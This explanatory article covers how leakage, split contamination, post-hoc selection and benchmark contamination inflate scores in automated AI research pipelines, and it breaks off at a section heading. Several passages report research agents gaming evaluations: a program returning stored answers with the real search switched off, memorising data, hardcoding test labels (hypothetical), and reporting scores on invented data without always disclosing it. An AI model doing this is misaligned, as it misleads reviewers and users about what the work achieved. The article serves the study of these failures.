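# Evaluation-pipeline failures in automated research: how leakage, split contamination and unreviewed anomalies make impressive results misleading

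## How an automated research pipeline turns data into a claim

In automated research, software carries out steps that a scientist would otherwise take, such as choosing a question, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. Most such software is now built around a research agent, a language model that can run code and use tools, and that carries out research steps without a person directing each one. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent if it, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. A run is one complete attempt by an agent, from question to report.

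A run usually ends in a score, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, and a paper that explains the score. The score can be higher than the method would achieve on new data. This can happen when information about the test reaches the model, when the agent reports the best of many attempts, or when it explains an odd result that it should have checked. People make these mistakes too, but automation creates more chances for them, because an agent can run a hundred experiments overnight and the same software may write the code, pick the result and review the paper.

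### One task, from question to report

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) uses an invented task that is small enough to follow from start to finish. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels a row "accept" if it meets all of several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol, and "reject" otherwise. The agent gets labelled rows and must produce a program that labels unseen rows.

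The rows are split into three sets. The program fits the model on the training set (20,000 rows), adjusting the model's parameters until its answers match the labels. The validation set (5,000 rows) is for choosing between fitted models, such as a small network and a large one. The test set (10,000 rows) is for estimating how well the chosen model performs. Test rows are held-out data, meaning they are not used for fitting or choosing, so that the estimate is fair.

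A third set is needed because the best of many validation scores tends to be too high. Suppose the agent tries 100 models, each of which would label exactly 80% of new rows correctly. Chance moves a score on 5,000 rows up or down by about 0.6 percentage points. If the models make their errors independently, the best of them will score about 81.4% on the validation set, although it is no better than the rest. Scoring that model on the untouched test set would give an estimate of around 80%. This correction is reliable only the first time the test set is used, which is why Luo and colleagues hold that researchers should use it once, for the final evaluation.

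The quantity at stake throughout is the overstatement:

overstatement = reported score − expected score on new data

Even a clean pipeline rarely has an overstatement of exactly zero. With 10,000 test rows and a true accuracy of 80%, luck shifts the score by about 0.4 points either way, so an overstatement of half a point means little, but one of six points means that something went wrong. The "new data" also have to be of the kind the claim is about. If the paper claims that a method learns symbolic rules in general, a high score on more rows from one rule does not establish that. Nobody can observe the second term of the formula directly. For an invented task, anyone can estimate it by generating fresh rows, but for a hospital dataset or a famous image collection, getting new data is often impossible or expensive, and the reported score then goes unchecked.

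A run starts with a question, which a person may supply or the system may propose. At this stage, the agent often also chooses the datasets and the measure of success. If it picks the four easiest datasets out of twenty, its method will look better than it is, even if every reported number is correct.

Then the agent writes code to load the rows, prepare them and fit a model. Data leakage, which enters at this step, is any use of information in building or choosing a model that would not be available when the model is applied. For example, an agent might look through all 35,000 labelled rows to find which symbol patterns go with "accept", and only afterwards split the rows into three sets. The patterns it found already reflect the test labels. Split contamination is a more direct form of leakage, in which test rows or their answers reach the model or the agent. The same row may appear in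 both the training and the test set, or a file of test labels may be in a folder that the agent can read. A language model may also have been trained on web text that includes a public test set. Luo and colleagues invented their task to prevent this.

The first model is seldom good, so the agent tries many more times. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) formalizes this loop. At step t, the agent reads the history of earlier configurations and their scores, (c₁, y₁) to (cₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁), and picks a new configuration cₜ. The system trains that model, measures a validation score yₜ = f(cₜ) + ε, where f(cₜ) is the configuration's real quality and ε is noise, and adds the pair (cₜ, yₜ) to the history. The agent sees only the score, so it cannot tell whether a high one reflects a good configuration or favorable noise, and it uses both kinds of result to choose the next configuration.

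Adaptive reuse means scoring many attempts on the same held-out data and using each score to shape the next attempt. This is ordinary practice with validation data, but it becomes a problem when the same data also supply the final score. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a loop that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop. It acknowledges that the winning model may overfit that set and recommends a separate test set for the final report, but notes that small private datasets may not allow one.

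At some point the pipeline has to choose among its results. In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the research plan, the code and each program's output, scores the program from 0 to 1, and keeps a pool of the highest scorers for further work. If the output includes test accuracy, test accuracy can influence which programs are kept. Choosing which experiment, metric or dataset to report after seeing the results is called post-hoc selection. A reader who is told that one model scored 81%, but not that 99 others were tried, will take the figure for the result of one fair trial.

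The agent then writes the paper from its notes and plots, and it can introduce errors here even if every experiment was sound. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed ones, which an experiment did produce but which the paper assigns to the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, a paper might list a validation accuracy as test accuracy. A check for fabricated numbers would miss this error because the number appears in the logs.

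Papers also include explanations and checks of their results. Suppose accuracy on the symbol task jumps from 79% to 97% after a small change to the learning rate. The jump is an anomaly, a result that would not be expected from the stated method and data, and a bug that let test rows into the training set would produce such a jump. The agent can investigate, or it can write that the new learning rate lets the network capture whether a count is odd or even. That would be a causal story, an explanation offered before anyone has tested it against rival explanations. A check may not help either if it is circular validation, which passes whether or not the claim is true. For example, an agent that guesses a rule, generates rows with that rule and tests its classifier on them will get a score near 100% whatever the real rule is.

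The last step is review, by a person or by another model. Reviewers mostly read the finished paper, sometimes with the code, so they see the 97% and the explanation but not the hundred experiments behind them. Automated reviewers can also give higher scores than people do. Schmidgall and colleagues had people and a language model grade Agent Laboratory's papers on the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model's overall scores averaged 6.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 from the people.

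### One number with three possible histories

A paper might report 86% accuracy for a method that would label only 80% of new rows correctly. An inflated score like this can come from an honest error, a careless choice or deliberate gaming.

A model's 86% accuracy on a 10,000-row test set may be the result of a bug. For example, the loading script might have copied 3,000 of the test rows into the training set, where the model memorised them. The model would then get all 3,000 right, plus 80% of the remaining 7,000, for a total of 8,600 correct answers. The agent running the pipeline could have followed the rules as it understood them without detecting the error.

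An agent might save time by scoring fifty models on only 200 test rows, then report the best score. If each model's true accuracy is 80%, each score has a standard error of almost three percentage points. If the models' errors are also independent, the best score will be about 86% on average. This mistake is avoidable, but the logs need not contain any evidence of an intent to mislead.

It may also have found the file with the test labels and put 3,000 of them into a lookup table inside its program. That would give the same total as the bug, 3,000 plus 5,600.

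Accuracy measures how often predictions match labels, regardless of how the predictions were produced. The reported accuracy and the six-point overstatement can therefore be the same in all three cases, and only the code and logs can be used to tell them apart. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. A test of the loading script would catch the bug but do little about an agent that searches for labels.

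An agent can game an evaluation without hiding what it is doing. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe an agent whose program returned a stored answer by default and kept the genuine search behind a switch that the evaluation never turned on. The comments in the code explained this openly, so it is hard to call it deceit, though it hardly counts as research. An agent whose instructions mention only a score may treat anything that raises the score as a solution. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which set coding agents to work on recordings of Quran recitation, offers some evidence for this reading. Telling the agents, in a single paragraph, that a held-out split existed ended literal memorisation of the data and removed a gap in raw scores between agents that had looked decisive. At least some of the gaming was therefore a response to how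 the task was set, and a ranking by raw score alone will favour the agent that games more readily.

### From The AI Scientist to teams of agents

Automated research predates language models. In the 2000s the Robot Scientist programme automated the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genetics, and automated machine learning (AutoML) later took over the search for algorithms and settings. Ding and colleagues point out that these systems had built-in checks. The Robot Scientist systems logged their hypotheses and the origins of those hypotheses in machine-readable form, and AutoML searched a limited space for an objective that software could verify. Agents built on language models can attempt far more open questions, most of which have no automatic check.

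The company Sakana AI and university partners released The AI Scientist in 2024. It proposed ideas, ran experiments from human-written code templates, wrote a paper and reviewed its own paper. Version 2, released in 2025, dropped the templates and explored a branching tree of experiments instead. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four experimental stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising experiment as the starting point for the next.

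Lu and colleagues sent three of their system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One, on a negative result, scored 6.33 on average, above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. People had filtered the system's outputs at every stage before the papers were sent. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering changed only the cost, since the system would have produced the same papers, among others, without it. That is true of the papers, but the one-in-three success rate describes a selected batch rather than what the system typically writes.

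Agent Laboratory followed in January 2025 and automates less of the research process. A person supplies the idea, and agents review the literature, run the experiments and write the report, with optional human feedback at each stage. With GPT-4o as the model, a paper cost $2.33 to produce.

In March 2026, Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a minimal version of the pipeline in which an agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change based on a single validation score. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes then sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. This result is stronger evidence than the 700 experiments, because the larger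 model was not used to choose the changes. Some critics considered the loop little more than AutoML. Karpathy replied that older methods could not write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments as a language model does.

The next systems used teams of agents. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in parallel on a shared file system, searching through about 10,000 experiments. Anthropic ran parallel Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared findings and could submit work for scoring without limit. In *Athanor* (October 2026), each agent reads a shared record of the whole team's jobs, measurements and notes before choosing its next step. A score that is high by chance can influence every agent that reads such a record.

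Such loops can still produce useful results. The best program from the Quran recitation experiments, produced in an hour of unattended work, did about ten times better on held-out data than the system it replaced, and it now runs in a working application. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), from November, separates the data that guide its search from the data behind its final figures. If no candidate beats the existing model on the search data, it keeps the existing model. The held-out figures showed improvement in 28 of 100 pipelines, which is more believable than a list of best validation scores would be, though less striking.

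### Three studies of where pipelines fail

Much of the evidence on research agents comes from three studies with different designs. Luo and colleagues ran controlled experiments on their symbol task. In August 2026, Fei and colleagues built AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs with notes on what went wrong in each. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues had agents write follow-ups to real scientific papers and published the grades in October. The findings of all three studies hold for the systems they tested.

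| Study | Systems and models | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Agent Laboratory; The AI Scientist v2 (default models, except o3-mini for v2's code) | Controlled trials on an invented task |
| Fei and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro; Codex with GPT-5-mini; Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 800 runs on 100 tasks |
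| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra; DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813; Kimi-K3; GLM-5.3 | 135 papers on 15 research directions |

Luo and colleagues looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics, and post-hoc selection. They made the data themselves, so they could design a test for each. To test for leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the system. With 20% flipped, even a program that applies the hidden rule perfectly should score only about 80%, so a reported score well above that reveals a leak. To test benchmark choice, they offered 20 versions of the task, graded by difficulty, under meaningless five-letter names. To test metric use, they defined two equally defensible measures of accuracy and arranged the label errors so that the two disagreed. To test for post-hoc selection,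 they swapped the test scores of finished experiments and watched whether the system's pick changed. They also had a language model audit completed projects, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code. The study is controlled but narrow, covering two open-source systems with 2025 models on one artificial task, and they advise caution in extending the results to other systems.

AutoResearchEval trades control for breadth, with 100 tasks that Fei and colleagues drew from published papers in seven scientific fields. The agent is given what earlier work had established and left unresolved, but not what the paper found. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and 30 have a measurable target. Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data files, and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns across six stages, from planning to self-review. An annotating agent then applied the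 patterns to all 800 runs. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, its agreement with them reached a kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.53 for a single call to a language model that saw only the transcript. The experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the pattern definitions, so agreement on new runs could be somewhat lower.

Each combination of model and tool attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much a second attempt would differ. The six models in Claude Code can be compared fairly with one another, but no model ran under more than one tool, so if GPT-5-mini in Codex behaves differently, the cause could be the model or Codex.

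Into the Unknown tests whether agents can do work that a scientist would accept. Ten scientists, nearly all with present or past ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. They also set conditions for each follow-up, which the agents knew in advance. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and the organisers relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing. Each submission consists of a paper, code and logs, and must pass on integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity requires, among other things, that the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs. Completeness requires the necessary files and records, and sufficiency requires meeting the scientist's own criteria for success. Under the strict grading, one failed item fails the whole category,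 so Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser grading that requires only 90% of the items to pass.

GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. It was also one of the nine contestants, so when grading its own papers it may have missed the same errors it missed when writing them.

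## Data leakage inside the experiment

A model usually scores better on its training rows than on new ones because it has learned accidents of the training set along with the real pattern. This is overfitting, and a clean test set reveals it. If a model labels 99% of its training rows correctly but only 80% of the test rows, the second figure is a rough estimate of how well it will do on new rows. Data leakage is harder to notice because it makes the test itself unreliable. Once information about the test rows has reached the model, the test score rises too, which narrows the gap that would have revealed the problem.

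In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) trace the inflated score to a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome. This relationship comes from how the data were collected, sampled or prepared, and it does not hold in the population the claim is about.

Accuracy can also fall after deployment because the data change. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on its own patients, with no leakage, and accuracy drops two years later when the hospital replaces its scanners. The original score was a fair estimate for the old scanners, whereas a score affected by leakage is wrong from the start.

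What counts as leakage depends partly on what the researchers claim. Kapoor and Narayanan call it leakage if researchers test a model on images from one hospital and claim that it works in hospitals generally. If the researchers claim only that it works in that hospital, Kapoor and Narayanan treat a later poor result at another hospital as a failure to generalise.

### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of data leakage. Four involve poor separation between training and test data, one involves inputs the model should not have, and three involve a test set that does not represent the cases the claim covers.

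The crudest error is to score the model on its own training data, with no separate test set. Heyman and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on family relations in 2001 and found this error in all of them, according to the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*.

Joint preprocessing means preparing the training and test rows together. A common case is oversampling, which balances a dataset by adding copies or near-copies of rows from the rarer class. If an agent oversamples before splitting the data, versions of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) identifies this order of steps in the papers that report very high accuracy at predicting which customers will cancel in a public telecom dataset.

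In joint feature selection, the researcher uses all the data, including the test labels, to choose the model's features. Barnett and colleagues found this in 23 of 41 genomics papers. Duplicate records can also leak test data into training. If a record appears twice in a dataset, a random split may put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set, as Alves and colleagues found in a toxicology study.

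An illegitimate feature is an input that, in real use, would be missing or make the prediction pointless. Filho and colleagues criticised a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient took hypertension drugs. An undiagnosed patient would not be on the drugs, and there is little left to predict for a patient already on them.

Test results for a forecasting model are unreliable if its training data include events later than those it has to predict. For example, a random split might put Thursday's server outage in the training set and Tuesday's in the test set. The model then predicts Tuesday's outage using data from Thursday, which would not be available in real use. Lyu and colleagues found this kind of leakage in 3 of 9 papers on IT operations.

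Training and test examples may also depend on each other, typically because they come from the same person. Oner and colleagues found a histopathology study with images of the same patients on both sides of the split, although its claim was about gene mutations in new patients. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) describes a similar problem in a 2021 system for recognising gestures filmed from a drone. Only six people performed the gestures, and the researchers used 90% of the samples for training and 10% for testing. If they split the video frames at random, as Varga infers from the description and the learning curves, all six people were in both sets. The reported accuracy of about 99% would then be little evidence of how well the system recognises other people's gestures.

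The last type is biased test sampling. Bone and colleagues pointed to a study of autism diagnosis that had left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Earlier work did not class this as leakage, and the word fits it less well because no information passes from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also creates spurious correlations and inflates scores.

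### Duplicates: how 70% becomes 76%

The effect of duplicates is easy to calculate in the worst case. Let a be the model's accuracy on new rows, and d the share of test rows that also sit in the training set. If the model recalls all of those perfectly and gets a share a of the others right, then

measured accuracy = d + (1 − d)a

Suppose 20% of test items duplicate training items, and a model answers all of those correctly from memory. If its true accuracy is 70%, it will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76, which overstates its accuracy by six percentage points. In general, the overstatement is d(1 − a), where d is the fraction of duplicates and a is the true accuracy. Weaker models gain more because they would otherwise get more of the duplicates wrong. With the same 20% of duplicates, a model with a true accuracy of 95% gains one point, and a model at 50% gains ten.

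Duplicates can therefore make a worse model rank above a better one, even when both are evaluated on the same contaminated test set. A method that memorises its training rows and has 70% accuracy on new rows would score 76%, ahead of a method that memorises nothing and has 74% accuracy on new rows.

Most models do not recall every row. If the model gets a share r of the duplicated rows right, measured accuracy is dr + (1 − d)a, and the overstatement is d(r − a). *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) copied a random fifth of the test rows, with their labels, into the training sets of three kinds of model. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% for guesswork, 100% for a perfect ranking). AUC rose by 2.55 points for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can isolate individual rows, but by only 0.65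 points for logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight and so can memorise little.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found the same pattern across six kinds of model and up to 2,047 datasets. Models that could fit individual rows more freely gained more from the copies. Once copies made up 10% or more, an unrestricted decision tree gained the most.

The formula can also be solved for a. If d is 20% and the score is 76%, then a = (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.70, but this assumes that the model gets every duplicated row right. Deleting the duplicated rows from the test set and scoring the model again is safer.

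### Feature selection: how noise becomes predictable

Joint feature selection can do far more damage than this, even if no row appears twice.

Suppose a laboratory measures 5,000 genes in tissue samples from 50 people, half of them ill, and that none of the genes is related to the illness. No method can then label new people with better than 50% accuracy. With only 50 people, however, every gene will still have some correlation with the labels by chance, typically about 0.14 in either direction. Among 5,000 genes, the strongest correlation will be around 0.5, and the top 100 will all be above roughly 0.33.

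An agent now selects those 100 genes using all 50 people, then evaluates a classifier by cross-validation. It divides the people into, say, ten groups, fits the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. Each test group is left out of the fitting, but its data helped choose the genes. Each gene is therefore slightly predictive of the right answer for the test people too, and the classifier combines these 100 weak signals into a confident and correct prediction.

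Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman ran this simulation for their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), using a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. The average cross-validation error was 3%, but the true error was 50%.

The fix is to select the genes again in each round, using only the nine training groups. The selected genes will still correlate with the labels in those nine groups, but they won't predict the labels in the tenth, so the measured accuracy falls back to about 50%.

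This matters more when there are many candidate features relative to the number of rows. The median dataset in Roth's collection has 18 features and 1,901 rows. If all 18 were noise, the strongest chance correlation would be around 0.05, too weak to help a classifier much. Roth found that joint feature selection made no noticeable difference at typical sizes, but added 1.8 points of AUC on average when the number of features exceeded a tenth of the number of rows. A research agent that generates hundreds of candidate features for a small dataset increases the risk of inflated results.

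### Which leaks inflate a score most

Sharma and Roth measured the effect of leakage by running each analysis twice on the same data, once correctly and once with a single deliberate leak. The table gives the average change in AUC, in percentage points. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Leak | Sharma, 8 datasets | Roth, number of datasets varies |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling columns using all rows | −0.01 | 0.0 |
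| Filling gaps with medians from all rows | −0.11 | – |
| Copying 20% of test rows into training | +1.52 | – |
| Selecting features using all labels | +1.93 (150 to 300 noise features added) | +1.8 (many features per row) |
| Target encoding using all labels | +2.42 | +2.1 |
| Oversampling before the split | – | +6.9 at 2,000 rows, +24.7 at 50 rows |
| Training on data from the future | – | +2.3 (14 datasets with genuine dates) |

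Scaling the data before splitting it, a common textbook example of leakage, matters least. A column's average over 1,000 rows is nearly the same as its average over 750 of them, and it contains no information about the labels. The leaks that raise scores either carry label information or put test rows into training.

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the rows in that category. If the average includes test rows, each test row's own label leaks into its input. Sharma added a meaningless categorical feature and varied the number of rows per category. The leak raised logistic regression's AUC by 5.87 points with about two rows per category, but by only 0.61 with fifty, because each row then contributes about a fiftieth of the average.

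These averages are probably a poor guide to the worst cases. Several of Sharma's datasets were so easy that the clean AUC was already above 98%, so leakage could add little. On a dataset about extramarital affairs, the target-encoding leak added 9.79 points. Both studies used tabular data and mostly simple models, so the figures may not carry over to images, text or large neural networks. Even two points of inflation can be enough to produce a claimed one-point improvement over an older method.

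Random splitting can completely hide leaks from the future, which only a split by date reveals. Roth found that the usual cross-validation does not reveal them because it shuffles the rows, so the supposedly clean score already benefits from the same mixing of dates.

### How common leakage is in human-run science

In a 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan listed 22 papers that had reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. The latest version of the list at Princeton University, from May 2024, has 41 papers covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

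Neither figure is a prevalence rate. The survey collected papers that had found errors, so a review that found none would not be on the list, and many entries don't give the number of studies examined. Among those that do, the share with errors varies widely, and averaging the shares would not give a leakage rate for science as a whole. Medvedeva and colleagues found problems in 156 of 171 studies in law, and those 156 make up almost a quarter of the 648. Li and colleagues found them in 18 of 122 neuroimaging studies.

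The count is also probably too low. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a lower bound because fields have different names for the same mistakes and most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

A study with leakage can still reach a correct conclusion, so the error must be corrected to see whether the result holds. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors in research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading political-science journals had reported that complex models were much better than logistic regression. Of the 12 papers they examined, four made this comparison, and all four had leakage. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and one used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. Readers could not have found these errors from the papers alone. After correction,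 the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

The civil-war case is a warning against generalizing from the near-zero figure for gap-filling in the table above. Sharma obtained that figure by removing values at random and filling them with simple medians. With more elaborate methods, or with data that are missing for a reason, filling gaps in the training and test data together can evidently change a paper's conclusion.

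### A test with a known ceiling

For most real datasets, nobody knows the highest score a method could legitimately reach, so a very good result may reflect either a leak or a discovery. Luo and colleagues removed this doubt in their symbol task by secretly flipping some labels, which limits the accuracy a method can legitimately reach.

If a share x of the test labels is flipped at random, a legitimate program can score above 1 − x only by luck. The limits were therefore 80% with 20% of labels flipped and 70% with 30% flipped. On 10,000 test rows with a limit of 80%, a score of 81% would be suspicious, and a score of 95% would be practically impossible unless the program had access to the flipped labels or was scored on a different test set.

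Luo and colleagues ran Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 twenty times each. In half of the runs they flipped labels only in the validation and test sets, and in the other half they flipped them in the training set too. They found no case of either system training on the test data.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70%. Its code used only part of the dataset, and on a small subset a one-point excess could easily be chance. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling five times. One excess was trivial (80.3% against a ceiling of 80%), but three runs reported 100% and another 97.48%. In all five runs, the system had subsampled the data or made up new data, although the instructions included a script for loading the full dataset. The papers it wrote sometimes didn't mention that it had done so.

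Subsampling alone can hardly explain the perfect scores. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 rows has about a two in ten billion chance of containing no wrong labels. Unless the samples were tiny, the runs that reported 100% were almost certainly scored on data without the flipped labels, which suggests they used the invented datasets. Luo and colleagues do not count this as leakage, since no test information reached the model. It would fall under Kapoor and Narayanan's category of test sets that do not match the claim. As with leakage, the resulting score does not measure performance on the task in the title.

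Kasirzadeh, one of the study's three authors, gave a different account in a conference talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025). The talk's published summary says that the systems peek at test data during training, and the transcript has a similar remark. The paper states the opposite and gives the result of every run, so the paper is the better source.

A ceiling catches only leaks that push the score above it. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60% on a task where guessing gives 50% and the ceiling was 70%, so a leak worth ten points would have gone unnoticed in any of them. In another run, Agent Laboratory invented a dataset to save time and reported 66%, also below the ceiling, so only an inspection of the code could reveal the substitution.

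### Leakage in code written by agents

At least one later system accessed its test data during model development. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) found this in an audit of their own research agent, described in *DiscoveryAgent*. They traced the access to a particular round of the research, returned to an earlier saved state, tightened the agent's restrictions and reran the affected work.

Preprocessing training and test data together appears to be more routine. *SemPipes* (2026) examined published code from two systems that write machine-learning pipelines, AIDE and CatDB, and found that both tended to join the two sets before scaling columns or filling in missing values. It cites three examples from each system and describes the check as superficial, so the rate is unknown. Most benchmarks of such agents do not publish the code the agents wrote, which makes a larger check difficult.

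The proposed explanation is that language models may have learned the habit from code written for Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contestants there aim for the best score on a fixed test set, and they commonly join the training and test sets. An older study makes this explanation plausible. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) ran an automatic detector over public data-science notebooks and flagged joint preprocessing in about 56% of those from two popular Kaggle competitions, compared with 12% of those on GitHub.

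Sharma and Roth's measurements suggest that agents' scores will barely change if they only scale columns or fill in medians this way. But agents with this habit may also apply it to oversampling or target encoding, where it does inflate scores. *MLE-STAR* (2025), a system that writes machine-learning code, addresses this by having a second model read the data-preparation code before each script runs and rewrite it if it seems to use test data.

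### How well automatic detectors work

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* presents a tool that reads code without running it. The tool tracks each dataset through the program and raises a warning if, for example, a statistic computed from the test rows ends up in the data used for fitting. On 94 notebooks labelled by its developers, 40 of its 41 warnings were correct, but it found only 40 of the 59 actual problems. Six of the misses were due to unsupported software libraries. The person who labelled the notebooks by hand also made mistakes, initially getting seven of them wrong.

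*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built this analysis into a code editor and added automatic repairs, such as moving the data split before the preprocessing. It did not measure detection accuracy again. If the code has used a test set repeatedly, the repair inserts a placeholder, and the user has to find new test data to replace it.

Trained models have not clearly done better than hand-written rules. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, tried three ways of training or prompting models to recognise leaky code. The best reached an F-2 score of 0.72. F-2 combines the share of leaks found with the share of warnings that are correct, giving more weight to the first. The 2022 tool's figures give the same F-2 score, though on different code.

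Language models can check for leakage by reading the paper and logs as well as the code. Luo and colleagues tested one on 200 research projects, half of them with leakage. Given only the paper, it flagged 47% of the leaky projects and 56% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. Given the code and logs too, it flagged 83% of the leaky projects and 22% of the clean ones. False alarms would still be a problem where leakage is less common. If ten projects in a hundred had leaks, the model would flag about 28, and only eight of those would be leaky. Luo and colleagues planted leaks by hand, for instance by altering the code so that the training set included the test set, and natural leaks may be subtler.

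Some leaks can be detected from the paper alone. Varga gave the drone-gesture paper to six language models and asked each to assess the evaluation and say whether the results were free of leakage. All six said that the training and test data were not independent. The evidence was in the paper, which gives the number of people and the 90–10 split. But Varga didn't test any papers with sound evaluations, so the models might give the same answer about those.

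Searching for suspicious phrases is a poor way to find leaks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build agents, scanned the files and logs available to its agents for phrases that might indicate leaked answers. The scan was deliberately oversensitive and produced 348 hits across seven tasks. A person read them all and found no leaks. The agents had often used "ground truth" to describe examples they had made up.

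Illegitimate features are perhaps the hardest type of leakage to detect automatically, because a column that reveals the answer may look like a useful one. *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning* (2026) planted answer-revealing columns in databases and used an automatic method to flag and remove them. The method also flagged many of the original columns, and removing those sometimes lowered performance even where the planted ones had done little harm. Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify each such feature from knowledge of the field rather than offering a general rule. Whether a blood-pressure drug is a fair input, for example, depends on what the doctor knows when the prediction is made.

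## Test questions and answers that reach the model or agent

An agent can split its data correctly and still have access to the test answers. Its language model may have memorised them during pretraining, which uses text taken largely from the web. The agent may also find them through a web search during the test, or in a file left in its working folder. Tools that look for leaks in the experiment's code will not detect any of this, because the code is correct.

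### Test questions in the training text

Most benchmarks are public and are copied across the web, so they easily end up in language models' training data. Outsiders usually cannot check this, because developers seldom publish that data. Even if the data is known to contain a test question, the effect on the score remains unclear, because the model may not have retained the answer or might have answered correctly anyway.

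Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured the effect by controlling which answers each copy of a model saw. In each of 2,048 small programming tasks, the model had to pick one of four values to complete a program. The right value was an arbitrary fact that nobody could work out from the task, so a model that had not seen it had a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Singh gave one copy extra training on the facts for half of the tasks, and another copy extra training on the rest. Every task then had one copy that had seen the answer and one that had not, so a difference between them could not be due to the task's difficulty.

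Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and changing the structure of the data or functions they used still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. Rephrasing a public benchmark may therefore not make it safe to reuse. But the gain on a real benchmark could be quite different, because Singh's training repeated each fact dozens of times, whereas a test question might appear in the pretraining text once or hundreds of times.

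It is also hard to tell memorised answers from general knowledge. BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, is supposed to test how well agents search, but some models can answer many of the questions without searching. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% this way. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5, counting a question as correct if any of four attempts was right. These models may have memorised parts of the benchmark. They may also be guessing from general knowledge. A model that has read about thousands of obscure films can often guess which one a question describes, and it could do the same with a new question. Only the memorised answers are contamination, but both make the score a poor measure of search.

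To remove this advantage, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions, each of which depends on a fact that was less than 90 days old when the set was built. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for either set. A model's rank on BrowseComp also did not reliably predict its rank on the new questions. Much of the BrowseComp score evidently came from what the models already knew. The comparison cannot show how much of that was memorised test answers, because new questions remove the benefit of memorised answers and of other prior knowledge at the same time.

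### Answers found by web search

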